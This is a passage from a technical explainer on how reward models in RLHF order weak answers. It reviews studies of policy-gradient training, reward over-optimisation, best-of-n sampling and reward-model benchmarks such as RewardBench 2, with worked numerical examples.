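The best answer gains the most, even though it never appeared in the data. Delta learning relies on this effect. But D now ranks above C, so the two weak answers are in the wrong order. With enough labels and training, the weights would approach their true values of 3 and 2.5, and the order would be right.

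In Gopalan and colleagues' three-answer example, training mostly on the two weak answers put them in the right order but made the best answer the least probable.

Yao and colleagues' results also suggest that a model's outputs can improve even when the training pairs are not ordered accurately. For commonsense questions, GPT-4o's scores were only 53.4% accurate on the tenth of Llama's pairs with the widest score gaps, yet all three measures improved after training. Across the four tasks, labels taken directly from the grades led to no more correct answers, on average, than GPT-4o's labels for the widest tenth. That comparison isn't entirely fair, since the grade-based labels weren't limited to wide gaps. The team found a weak link between label accuracy and how wrong the remaining errors were, and no significant link with correct answers or calibration, although biographies clearly benefited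 from better labels.

The calibration results don't show whether a model has learned which wrong answers are worse, because it could become better calibrated by giving all its wrong answers lower probability. A direct test would take wrong answers to new questions, rank them by the trained model's implicit reward, and compare that ranking with the answers' grades. Yao and colleagues already had graded wrong answers that could be used for this test.

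## When misordered weak answers harm later training

Developers often use a learned score to train a model further, and if the score misorders weak answers, that can change what the model learns to write. Whether it does depends largely on which answers the model already produces. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyzed this in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* for policy-gradient training, the usual method for the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF. Each update tends to make answers that score above the model's current average more probable and the others less probable.

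The reward model's scores are a proxy for the true reward that developers care about. Shang and colleagues classify errors in the proxy by how they affect the true reward during training. Harmful errors slow or reverse its rise, benign errors make almost no difference, and beneficial errors make it rise faster than perfect scores would.

### How strongly an answer pulls

In the simplest version of the theory, each answer has its own logit, an adjustable number whose exponential is proportional to the answer's probability. During training, the logit of answer y changes at the rate

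p(y) · (r(y) − V)

where p(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its proxy reward, and V is the average proxy reward of the model's answers. We can call this rate the answer's pull. An answer that the model almost never writes has almost no pull, however high its score, while a common answer that scores slightly above average can have a strong one.

Suppose a model writes four answers with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 and true rewards of 1, 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The table compares perfect scores with two kinds of error.

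| Answer | Probability | True reward | Pull with correct scores | Pull with the last two scores swapped | Pull with answer 4 scored at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.09 | −0.03 | 0.12 |

Swapping the scores of the two weakest answers, 3 and 4, leaves the average score at 0.1 and doesn't change how strongly training pushes answers 1 and 2. Because answers 3 and 4 start out equally probable, the swap only exchanges how their probabilities change, and answers 1 and 2 have the same probabilities throughout training as they would without the error. The true reward rises 20% more slowly at first because answer 4's probability now falls more slowly than answer 3's, but this slowdown disappears once both answers are rare.

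Scoring answer 4 at 0.8 is much worse. The average proxy reward rises to 0.4, training pushes toward answer 4 twice as strongly as toward the best answer, and the true reward initially falls. Answer 1 still has the highest score, so training should favour it in the end, but only after shifting toward the worst answer.

Scores below 0.8 can also do damage. Answer 4 gains probability from its own pull at any score above about 0.23. Above 0.55 it pulls harder than answer 1, and above about 0.63 it makes the true reward fall at first. At a score of 0.1, it would wrongly rank above answer 3 but would still lose probability. Shang and colleagues call this kind of error benign because the wrong score is below the model's initial average proxy reward. In their idealised training, that average never falls, so an answer that starts below it stays below it.

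They also classify errors on very improbable answers as benign, and prove that such errors hardly affect the trained model. However, the guarantee covers only extremely improbable answers, because the probability it allows shrinks exponentially with training time. For an error of size 1, it keeps the effect on the model's probabilities within one percentage point for one unit of time only if the affected answers start with a combined probability below about one in a million. The best answer's logit in the example rises by only about 0.09 in that time. Rare answers probably matter little over longer runs too, but the proof doesn't establish this for realistic runs.

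### When a model writes only weak answers

On a hard prompt, nearly all of the model's answers may be weak. Suppose it gives an answer worth 0 with probability 20% and an answer worth −0.2 with probability 80%. With correct scores, the average reward is −0.16, and the pull is 0.032 on the better answer and −0.032 on the worse one. Training therefore raises the average true reward from −0.16 towards 0.

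If the reward model swaps the two scores, the average proxy reward becomes −0.04 and both pulls change sign. Training now favours the worse answer, and the true reward falls towards −0.2. The same swap did little harm in the four-answer example because both scores were below the average of 0.1, so the model was moving away from both answers. Here the worse answer's score is above average, so the model moves towards it.

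An occasional good answer doesn't help much at first. If one in every thousand attempts gives an answer worth 1, that answer's pull is about 0.001, roughly a thirtieth of the wrongly favoured answer's.

Training on samples makes this situation more common. GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, samples a group of answers to each prompt and uses the group's average score in place of the expected score V. If 5% of a model's answers to a prompt are good, a group of 16 contains no good answer 44% of the time (0.95^16), and the update from that group depends entirely on how the reward model scores the weak ones. The standard version also divides each score's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so a group split evenly between scores of 0 and −0.2 produces as strong an update as one split evenly between 1 and −1.

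The simple formula for pull is exact only if answers share no features. In Shang and colleagues' general setting, each answer has a feature vector φ(y), and its logit is a weighted sum of those features. The logit then changes at the rate

sum over all answers z of p(z) · (r(z) − V) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

where ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors, which measures how much the answers have in common. Suppose all the vectors in the four-answer example have length 1, and answer 3 has an inner product of 0.5 with the best answer and shares nothing with the others. With correct scores, the best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.09 − 0.5 · 0.03 = 0.075. After the swap, the rate is 0.09 − 0.5 · 0.09 = 0.045. A wrong order among weak answers can therefore slow the best one by 40%. Answers from a real language model share words, facts and style, so the harmless swap in the table is close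 to a best case.

### Errors that speed up training

Even perfectly accurate scores can hinder training. If a model often writes a fairly good answer and seldom writes an excellent one, training reinforces the fairly good answer more, and the model can get stuck on it. In that case, scoring the fairly good answer too low helps training.

Shang and colleagues tested this with one answer worth 1, one worth 0.8 and the rest worth −1. If the model gives the best answer a probability of 1% and the mediocre one 50%, correct scores give them pulls of about 0.011 and 0.44, so the mediocre answer's pull is about forty times as large. If the reward model instead scores the mediocre answer at −1, only the best answer scores above average.

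In the experiments, models trained with correct scores first moved most of their probability to the mediocre answer and stalled there. Models trained with the wrong score, which tied the mediocre answer with the worst ones, moved directly towards the best answer. The difference in training time grew as the best answer's starting probability fell. In this case, failing to rank the mediocre answer above the worst ones improved the result.

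Training stalls because an answer with nearly all the probability brings V close to that answer's reward, so every pull becomes small. If the mediocre answer has 99.9% of the probability and the best answer has the rest, the best answer's pull is only about 0.0002.

Shang and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much longer training can take with correct scores than with the helpful error. If p* is the starting probability of the best answer, the time to reach a high true reward is at least proportional to p*^(−14/13) with correct scores and at most proportional to p*^(−1) with the helpful error. Making the best answer a million times rarer increases the ratio of these bounds only about threefold, although the real gap may be wider. The proof also covers only extreme starting points. With the rewards from the experiment, it requires the mediocre answer to start with a probability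 above 90% and the best answer with one below about one in a million.

The conclusion also depends on how similar the answers are. If the best and mediocre answers have a negative inner product, training the model towards the mediocre one makes the best one less likely, and the model may never reach it. If they are very similar, learning the mediocre answer helps the model find the best one, so giving the mediocre answer a low score could do harm.

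The theory simplifies real training mainly by using a linear model instead of a neural network, exact gradients instead of estimates from samples, and a single prompt. It also has no KL penalty to hold the model near the reference model. In further controlled experiments, gradients estimated from samples produced similar trends.

### Whether to reward half-right answers

Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model, in a task where the correct order of answers was known. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and added two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. They trained Qwen3 1.7B with GRPO using two kinds of reward. One gave half a point for each constraint met. The other gave a full point for meeting both and nothing otherwise, so answers that met one constraint scored the same as answers that met neither.

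When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half marks for meeting only one could lead it to learn just the easier constraint, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the two constraints started out about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. In this task, half marks ordered the weak answers more accurately but sometimes produced the worse model.

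In some cases where one constraint started out much easier, however, the model learned both constraints quickly with half marks and failed with the all-or-nothing reward. A model that almost never produces a fully correct answer has almost nothing to learn from under an all-or-nothing reward. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which starting with partial credit and switching later worked better than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout. They also propose a measure of reward accuracy that ignores errors on answers scoring below the model's average.

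### Over-optimisation and the top of the ranking

Stronger training against a proxy eventually makes the proxy's errors matter more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect, called reward over-optimisation. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels.

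When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve

d · (a − b · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Larger reward models and more comparisons generally gave better gold scores. The gold model labelled every pair according to its own scores, without random mistakes, so noisy labels can't explain the decline. The study doesn't show which part of the ranking was wrong.

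Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that the harm comes mainly from errors in scoring the top answers. Their theorem assumes that training reaches the exact solution of the RLHF objective. In the theorem, an answer's true reward is its percentile, so a reward of 0.7 means the answer is better than 70% of what the reference model writes. The reward model may put answers at the wrong percentiles, but it must use every percentile equally often.

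Write g(u) for the true percentile of the answer that the reward model places at percentile u. The trained model's win rate against the reference model is then

(integral from 0 to 1 of g(u) · exp(u/β) du) / (β · (exp(1/β) − 1))

The KL divergence depends only on β, so training with two reward models that differ only in their errors produces language models equally far from the reference. The factor exp(u/β) gives high scores far more weight than low ones. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores gets 63% of the total weight, and the bottom half gets 0.7%.

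The table applies the formula to a reward model that reverses the order within half of the ranking and gets everything else right.

| β | KL divergence | Win rate, correct order | Bottom half reversed | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 58.2% | 56.6% | 55.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 80.7% | 79.2% | 63.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90.0% | 89.8% | 59.5% |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 52.0% |

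If the top half is reversed, the win rate rises and then falls as training gets stronger, as the gold score did in the 2022 experiments. If the bottom half is reversed, the win rate keeps rising, and the error makes almost no difference once training is strong. When training is weak, the two errors lower the win rate by similar amounts. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward model that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly gives a nearly optimal win rate at moderate KL divergence.

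In these calculations, reordering weak answers within the bottom half seems to have little effect, but none of those answers move into the top half. The formula gives large weights to answers with high proxy scores, whatever their true quality. If the reward model swaps the best 1% of answers with the worst 1%, the win rate at β = 0.1 falls from 90.0% to 80.6%, a drop of about 9 points, compared with 0.2 for reversing the whole bottom half.

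The percentiles also depend on the model and the prompt, so an answer that is weak by an absolute standard can still be the best that a particular model produces. If a model gives only the answers worth 0 and −0.2, the answer worth 0 is at the top of its distribution, and confusing the two is a serious error under the theorem too.

### Testing accuracy at the top

Zhang and colleagues tested their argument with rubrics instead of reward models trained on pairs. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and an answer's reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and a smaller model checked the answers against them. The team then refined the rubrics by showing GPT-4.1 two answers and prompting it to add criteria that distinguish them. Some pairs came from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and others from a better one (Gemini 2.5 Pro).

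They trained Qwen3 8B Base on each set of rubrics with GRPO and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of the stronger Qwen3 8B. They also measured how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of answers from each of these two models.

| Pairs used to refine the rubrics | Accuracy on the stronger model's answers | Accuracy on the base model's answers | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health prompts |
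|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% |

Some accuracies are below 50% because the team counted ties as errors. In the most informative comparison, a great pair led to higher accuracy than a good pair on the stronger model's answers, but lower accuracy on the base model's. The great pair also produced the better model after training, which supports the argument about the top of the ranking.

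In the last two rows, however, the rubrics that produced the best model were slightly less accurate than the runner-up on the stronger model's answers, and the most accurate of all on the base model's. These differences are small, but they leave open the possibility that accuracy on weaker answers matters too. Neither accuracy column covers only the worst answers in a candidate set, because the weaker pairs are ordinary answers from the model the team was about to train.

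In longer runs on health and finance prompts, win rates peaked early and then fell quickly under the initial rubrics or rubrics refined with a single pair. Under rubrics refined with four great pairs from varied models, they declined much later. The team used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the results, to rule out differences in preferences between the two roles, but this may make the rubrics seem more effective than they would with another judge.

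### Choosing the best of n samples

Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model without further training. The language model writes n answers, and the one the reward model scores highest becomes the output. Scoring errors matter only if they change which answer scores highest.

If 5% of a model's answers are good, a set of 16 samples contains only weak answers 44% of the time, and the reward model can then only select a weak one. Suppose good answers are worth 1, weak answers are evenly split between 0 and −0.2, and the reward model always scores good answers highest. The selected answer is worth about 0.56 on average if the reward model also orders the weak answers correctly, and about 0.47 if it reverses them. With 64 samples, all are weak only 4% of the time, and the same error lowers the average by less than 0.01.

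Drawing more samples doesn't help on prompts where the model has no good answers. Suppose 10% of answers are good on half of the prompts and none are good on the other half. The average is still 5%, but 16 samples are now all weak 59% of the time, and 64 samples are all weak 50% of the time. On the prompts with no good answers, the order of the weak answers always determines the output.

Even then, only the top of that order matters. If all 16 samples are weak, swapping the two lowest-scoring ones doesn't change the output, because neither would be selected. In policy-gradient training, however, the score of every sampled answer affects the update.

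### Weak answers with the highest scores

The best-of-n examples so far rest on the assumption that good answers score above weak ones. This ordering becomes harder to guarantee as n grows, because more weak answers could receive an unusually high score.

Suppose 5% of answers are good and the reward model scores them all exactly 2, while the weak answers are equally bad and their scores are normally distributed with an average of 0. If the standard deviation is 0.5, best-of-64 returns a weak answer about 4% of the time, nearly always because the sample contains no good one. If the standard deviation is 1, it returns a weak answer about 76% of the time, although a good answer still outscores a randomly chosen weak one 97.7% of the time. Because the weak answers are equally bad, no ordering of them is wrong, and the harm comes entirely from how widely the reward model spreads their scores.

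Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores grows roughly as μ + σ√(2 log n). The mean matters most when n is small and the spread matters most when n is large. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, the wrong answers catch up at about

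n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2 · (σ_w − σ_c)²))

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. With standard deviations of 0.5 and 1 and a gap of 1 between the means, that happens at about 7 samples. With a gap of 2, it takes about 3,000. The formula is a rough approximation that ignores how common correct answers are.

The team used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, mostly in mathematics and programming. In the three settings for which they report detailed statistics, correct answers had a higher average score than wrong answers under every reward model. The scores of wrong answers had the larger variance in 16 of the 18 combinations of reward model and setting.

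A larger variance in the scores of wrong answers doesn't necessarily mean that more of them score near the top. On GSM8K, these scores had a longer tail on the low side than on the high side under all six reward models, so some of the extra variance came from very low-scoring answers, which best-of-n selection can't choose.

Best-of-n accuracy shows the effect more directly. The table gives this accuracy for all problems and for those the team identified as cases of reward hacking, in which wrong answers eventually score highest.

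| Reward model | All problems, n = 32 → 8,192 | Reward-hacking cases, n = 32 → 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 1.7B | 32.6% → 37.3% | 15.8% → 3.7% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 4B | 33.1% → 37.5% | 25.2% → 17.9% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 33.5% → 39.5% | 15.7% → 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (RewardBench 2) | 31.5% → 34.3% | 19.0% → 5.7% |

Drawing more samples raised accuracy on average but lowered it sharply on some problems. The second column includes only problems where accuracy fell, so it shows how large the decline can be but not how common it is. Yano and colleagues also tested a rule that stops sampling when the scores suggest that wrong answers will soon dominate. With the smallest Skywork model, the rule raised accuracy on the failing problems from 3.7% to 7.9% at the largest n, used 28% fewer samples, and left overall accuracy almost unchanged.

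Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, found that failures at the top were rare. They write Q(u) for the average true reward of answers at percentile u of the proxy score, which makes the average true reward of best-of-n

integral from 0 to 1 of Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

With n = 64 samples, about half of the weight is on answers scoring above the 99th percentile, so a fault confined to the top 1% of scores can have a large effect. It can be proved that more samples can make the output worse only if Q turns downward somewhere, meaning that over some range of scores, higher-scoring answers are worse on average.

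In the 2022 study, Gao and colleagues pointed out that if the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both the reward and the noise are normally distributed, answers with higher scores are always better on average. The true reward would then never fall, so the errors behind the decline they observed must have taken another form. Gui and colleagues show that normally distributed errors can still cause a decline if they are larger for some answers than for others. For a very high score s, the log-probability of an answer receiving it is roughly −s²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the error, so a larger σ eventually outweighs any fixed advantage in quality. If the reward model's errors are largest on the worst answers, then among enough answers, one of the worst will score highest.

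In the most severe simulated case, best-of-n did worse than picking an answer at random. In one simulation where best-of-n failed, the reward model still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. The unreliable scoring that misorders weak answers can therefore also put some of them at the top, even if the reward model seems accurate overall.

Gui and colleagues tested how often real reward models fail in this way, using public data with 32 answers per prompt, 13 reward models and five tasks. In 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all on the programming benchmark MBPP+, the four highest-scoring answers were less often correct than the average answer. For one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two samples and was 5.9 points lower at 32. For three others, including one with 340 billion parameters, picking a single answer at random was best, and accuracy was 7.6 to 17.1 points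 lower with 32 samples.

These results are compatible with the steep declines at n = 8,192, because a fault in the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until n is around 1/δ. Tests with 32 answers can't detect a fault confined to the top thousandth. Gui and colleagues also averaged over all the prompts in a task, which can hide failures on individual problems. Both studies grade answers only as right or wrong, so neither shows whether the wrong answers that reach the top are worse than other wrong answers.

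Limiting the number of samples on the six failing combinations raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points. The score pattern at the top predicted where a limit would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy over all pairs did so about as well.

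## What reward-model tests measure about weak answers

Developers can't run a full training experiment with every reward model they consider, so they usually compare reward models on a benchmark first. The standard measure is accuracy, which is how often a reward model scores the good answer in a pair above the bad one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to the widely used RewardBench, sets three bad answers against each good one. This makes the test stricter, but it still doesn't measure how a reward model orders the bad answers.

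### How a four-answer item works

The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are questions that people asked AI models in real conversations and that earlier benchmarks hadn't used.

| Domain | Items | What makes an answer wrong | How the team checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It breaks a stated constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program tested the constraint |
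| Mathematics | 183 | Its result is wrong | Majority vote among models' answers, then by hand |
| Safety | 450 | It complies with a request that it should refuse | Written criteria, then by hand |
| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly different question | The team generated it from an altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | It is not one of several acceptable answers | By hand |

Outside the Ties domain, each item has one right answer and three wrong ones. The reward model scores all four separately and passes if the right answer gets the highest score. Random scoring would pass 25% of the time. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

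None of these checks ranks the wrong answers against each other. Sometimes they can't be ranked because they make the same mistake. One item asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°, and all three wrong answers call it obtuse. Wrong answers to other items could be ranked. For example, when a prompt asks for an emoji after every sentence, an answer that misses one sentence is counted as just as wrong as an answer with no emojis.

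The four Moon answers could form such an item, with A as the right answer and B, C and D as the wrong ones. The table gives invented scores for three reward models.

| Answer | True score | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 1.1 | −1.5 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 0 | −1.5 | 1.1 | −1.5 |
| Result | – | Pass | Pass | Fail |
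| Pairs in the right order | – | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

A model passes if it scores A highest, whichever of the six possible orders it puts the three weak answers in. The second model passes even though it ranks the weak answers in exactly the reverse of the correct order. The third model ranks them correctly but fails because it scores B slightly above A.

A reward model passes an item only if it scores the right answer above every weak answer, so the result does depend on the highest-scoring weak answer. Suppose a reward model scores the right answer above a single wrong one 90% of the time. If all the scores are normally distributed with the same spread, it will pass about 78% of four-answer items. This could explain part of why models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs.

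The best model in the paper's results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1. It passed 98.4% of the Focus items but only 66.3% of those on precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model acting as a judge, scored 79.5. These figures are from 2025, and newer models may score higher. On each failed item, the model ranked a wrong answer first, but the scores don't show whether it was the least bad of the three wrong answers or the worst.

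### Equal answers in the Ties domain

Some questions have several equally good answers, and a reward model shouldn't strongly prefer any one of them. The Ties domain tests this with prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones. Its score combines two checks. Every correct answer must score above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers must be wider than the spread among the correct ones.

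Suppose a reward model scores the correct answers red, green and blue at 2.4, 2.1 and 1.9, and the highest-scoring wrong answer, brown, at 0.9. The gap between blue and brown is 1.0 and the spread among the correct answers is 0.5, so both checks pass. If red scored 4.0, the first check would still pass, but the spread would be 2.1 and the second would fail.

Neither check measures how a reward model ranks the wrong answers against each other. Brown is at least a color, but a reward model could score it below "sandwich" without penalty. The checks also don't test whether equally wrong answers get similar scores, which can matter a lot. In the earlier best-of-64 example, the weak answers were all equally bad, and the reward model often picked one only because their scores were so spread out. The Ties method could test this if each item included a group of equally wrong answers.

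### Predicting best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. They had each of 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to each question in seven other tests, which covered subjects including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

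A close match makes sense, because both the benchmark and best-of-n depend on which answer scores highest. The match may not extend to prompts where every answer is weak. Each benchmark item outside Ties contains a right answer, so the benchmark never requires a choice among wrong ones. Most of the seven other tests mark answers right or wrong, so they also wouldn't show whether a reward model had picked the least bad of 16 wrong answers.

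Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The team used 17 of the reward models to train Tülu 3 8B with PPO, a policy-gradient method. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, while a version trained with DPO scored 60.3.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tülu, decent to good | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
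| Three built on Tülu, deliberately poor | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tülu, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the poor reward models, which the team had trained on reversed preferences. Among the nine decent ones, benchmark scores barely predicted results after PPO, and the best result came from the reward model with the second-lowest score. The highest-scoring reward model, at 72.9, improved the language model by only 0.4 points.

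Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last two rows to a mismatch between the reward model and the language model. A reward model worked best when it started from the same line of models as the language model and had trained on similar prompts. Four other sets of benchmark scores showed the same pattern, so choosing a different benchmark wouldn't have helped. Errors in scoring weak answers might also contribute, because PPO uses the score of every sampled answer, but the study didn't measure those errors.

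### Ignoring errors that do little harm

Ordinary accuracy counts every error equally, though some hardly affect training. Shang and colleagues therefore developed harm-aware accuracy, based on their distinction between harmful, benign and beneficial errors. An item counts as correct if

highest score among the rejected answers < the larger of r(preferred) and V

where r is the reward model's score and V is its average score for answers sampled from the language model before training. An error is forgiven if every rejected answer scores below V, because training will usually make such answers less probable anyway.

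Harm-aware accuracy gives sensible results for the two earlier examples of swapped scores. With four answers, both swapped scores were below the average, so the measure does not count the error, which did little damage. With only the two weak answers, the swap put the worse one above the average, so the measure counts the error, which reversed the direction of training.

Harm-aware accuracy therefore ignores many errors among weak answers, but which ones it ignores depends on what the language model already writes. It can also ignore too many, because V comes from the language model's own answers while the preferred and rejected answers come from a fixed dataset. If a reward model overrates the language model's answers, V rises and more of the reward model's errors are ignored. A reward model that scored every sampled answer above every answer in the dataset would have a harm-aware accuracy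 of 100%. This risk is plausible because Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor answers from the model they were built on.

Another version also gives less weight to items whose answers the language model is unlikely to write. It multiplies the probabilities of all the answers in an item, after adjusting each for length, and uses the product as the item's weight.

Shang and colleagues tested the measures on four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They trained each language model on UltraFeedback prompts with each of 13 reward models separately, running each combination three times. ArmoRM, a reward model they hadn't used for training, stood in for the true reward. For each language model, they ranked the 13 reward models by accuracy and by how much the true reward rose during training, and calculated the correlation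 between the two rankings.

Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher correlation than ordinary accuracy. It also led to better choices of reward model, as measured by regret. Regret is the percentage of the best possible improvement lost by picking the reward model with the highest accuracy. If the best reward model raises the true reward by 0.10 and the chosen one raises it by 0.08, the regret is 20%. Weighting by probability didn't consistently help.

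Even so, every correlation was below 0.4, and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.55 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. The team found similar trends with RewardBench 2 items, a different set of prompts, a different stand-in for the true reward, and a GPT model as judge. This repeated pattern supports the claim that harm-aware accuracy is somewhat better, but neither measure is a reliable way to choose a reward model for reinforcement learning.

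None of this isolates the effect of misordered weak answers. Whether harm-aware accuracy penalizes an error depends on the rejected answers' scores, not their true rank, so it can also fail to penalize an error on an excellent answer that the reward model badly underrates.

### How badly a reward model errs

Tests can also measure the size of each error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this in its study of ordinal feedback, in which raters also record how strongly they prefer an answer. The HelpSteer2 dataset, for example, has seven levels from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better).

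Their method learns a set of thresholds along with the reward model. If m is the margin between two answers and t is the threshold between one level and the next, then

P(rating at or below that level) = σ(t − m)

Suppose the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and the margin is 1. The predicted chance is 12% for significantly better, 26% for better, 24% for slightly better and 20% for about equal. That leaves an 18% chance that the rater prefers the other answer.

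Like the response times in ResponseRank, these ratings could help to order weak answers that always lose, but the paper doesn't test this use.

The comparison of error sizes used two reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on HelpSteer2. The Bradley–Terry model learned only from which answer won, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and the ordinal model learned from the graded ratings. On the original RewardBench, the Bradley–Terry model misordered 433 pairs and the ordinal model 282, or 35% fewer. In the pairs it misordered, the Bradley–Terry model scored the worse answer 3.827 points higher on average, compared with 0.501 for the ordinal model. The largest errors were around 20 points for the Bradley–Terry model and about 2.5 for the ordinal model.

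Only the error counts are directly comparable, not the error sizes, because Afsharrad and colleagues define the error margin as the raw difference between two scores and don't adjust for each model's scale. Dividing all the ordinary model's scores by 7.6 would reduce its average error to 0.50 without changing the order of any pair. The ordinal method also keeps scores small by penalizing large thresholds. Without that penalty, training can keep lowering the loss by stretching the scores and thresholds together. The largest error is about five times the average in both models, as it would be if the errors differed only in scale.

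Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 3.827 means the reward model gives the worse answer a 98% chance of winning, so the ordinary model was badly overconfident when it was wrong. Whether this harms later training depends on the method. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, so multiplying all the scores by the same positive number makes no difference. Malik and colleagues converted scores to ranks to avoid the problem in their analysis of reward models' biases.

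Another test in the ordinal study does adjust for scale. The team fitted thresholds to the margins of three other reward models after training them with simpler ways of using graded ratings. On 448 new pairs, the ordinal model's predicted rating was off by 1.06 levels on average, compared with 1.73 to 2.67 for the others. This is better evidence that its margins reflect the strength of preferences, although the comparison didn't include the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The advantage in accuracy also varied, with the main ordinal method having the highest RewardBench average in three of six combinations of language model and dataset.

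A reward model can make a minor mistake by a large score margin, even on a common scale. In the Moon example, it might score D above C by 3 points, or above A by 0.1. The first error has the larger margin but is less serious, because D's true quality is only 0.5 below C's and 3 below A's. A measure of how much an error matters needs to include this true gap, which a label that only marks one answer as better doesn't provide.

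### What a test by rank would need

To test directly how a reward model orders weak answers, researchers would first need several poor answers to the same prompt, with a known order. Broad quality labels don't provide that order. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels answers as good, normal or bad so that a reward model's scores reflect absolute quality as well as relative preference, but two bad answers get the same label.

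The precise-instruction items in RewardBench 2 could be adapted to test how reward models rank weaker answers. A prompt could state three constraints and come with four answers that meet three, two, one and none of them. A program could check the constraints, so the grades would be reliable. Malik and colleagues already take all the answers to such a prompt from one language model, because otherwise it is unclear whether a poor answer that meets a constraint is better than a good answer that doesn't. The number of constraints met is a fair grade only if the constraints matter about equally.

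The poor answers should also contain natural mistakes. Malik and colleagues took some of the wrong answers in their factuality items from models instructed to insert subtle errors and others from models answering normally. The natural errors were harder for reward models to detect, so a test made only of planted errors would probably overstate how well they detect errors.

Open-ended answers need a different source of labels. For factuality, the team kept only items on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed, which removed about 30%. The same filter could remove the closest pairs of weak answers, which are the most likely to be misordered. Collecting several human votes per pair would keep these pairs in the test and show how much people agree.

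The votes also limit the accuracy a reward model can reach. In the Moon example, a perfect reward model would match a single rater's choice 88% of the time on A and B, but only 62% on C and D. Unless the results account for this, rater disagreement would look like the model's failure to rank weak answers.

Results would then need to be split by rank, with equal gaps in quality at each end. In the constraint test, the best two answers differ by one constraint and so do the worst two, so any difference in accuracy would not come from the number of constraints. In Yao and colleagues' puzzle results, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to chance on the two worst grades, a drop that an overall figure could hide. For example, with four answers per prompt, a reward model that correctly orders 95% of pairs containing the best answer and 65% of the rest would score 80% overall, the same as one that gets 80% of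 both.

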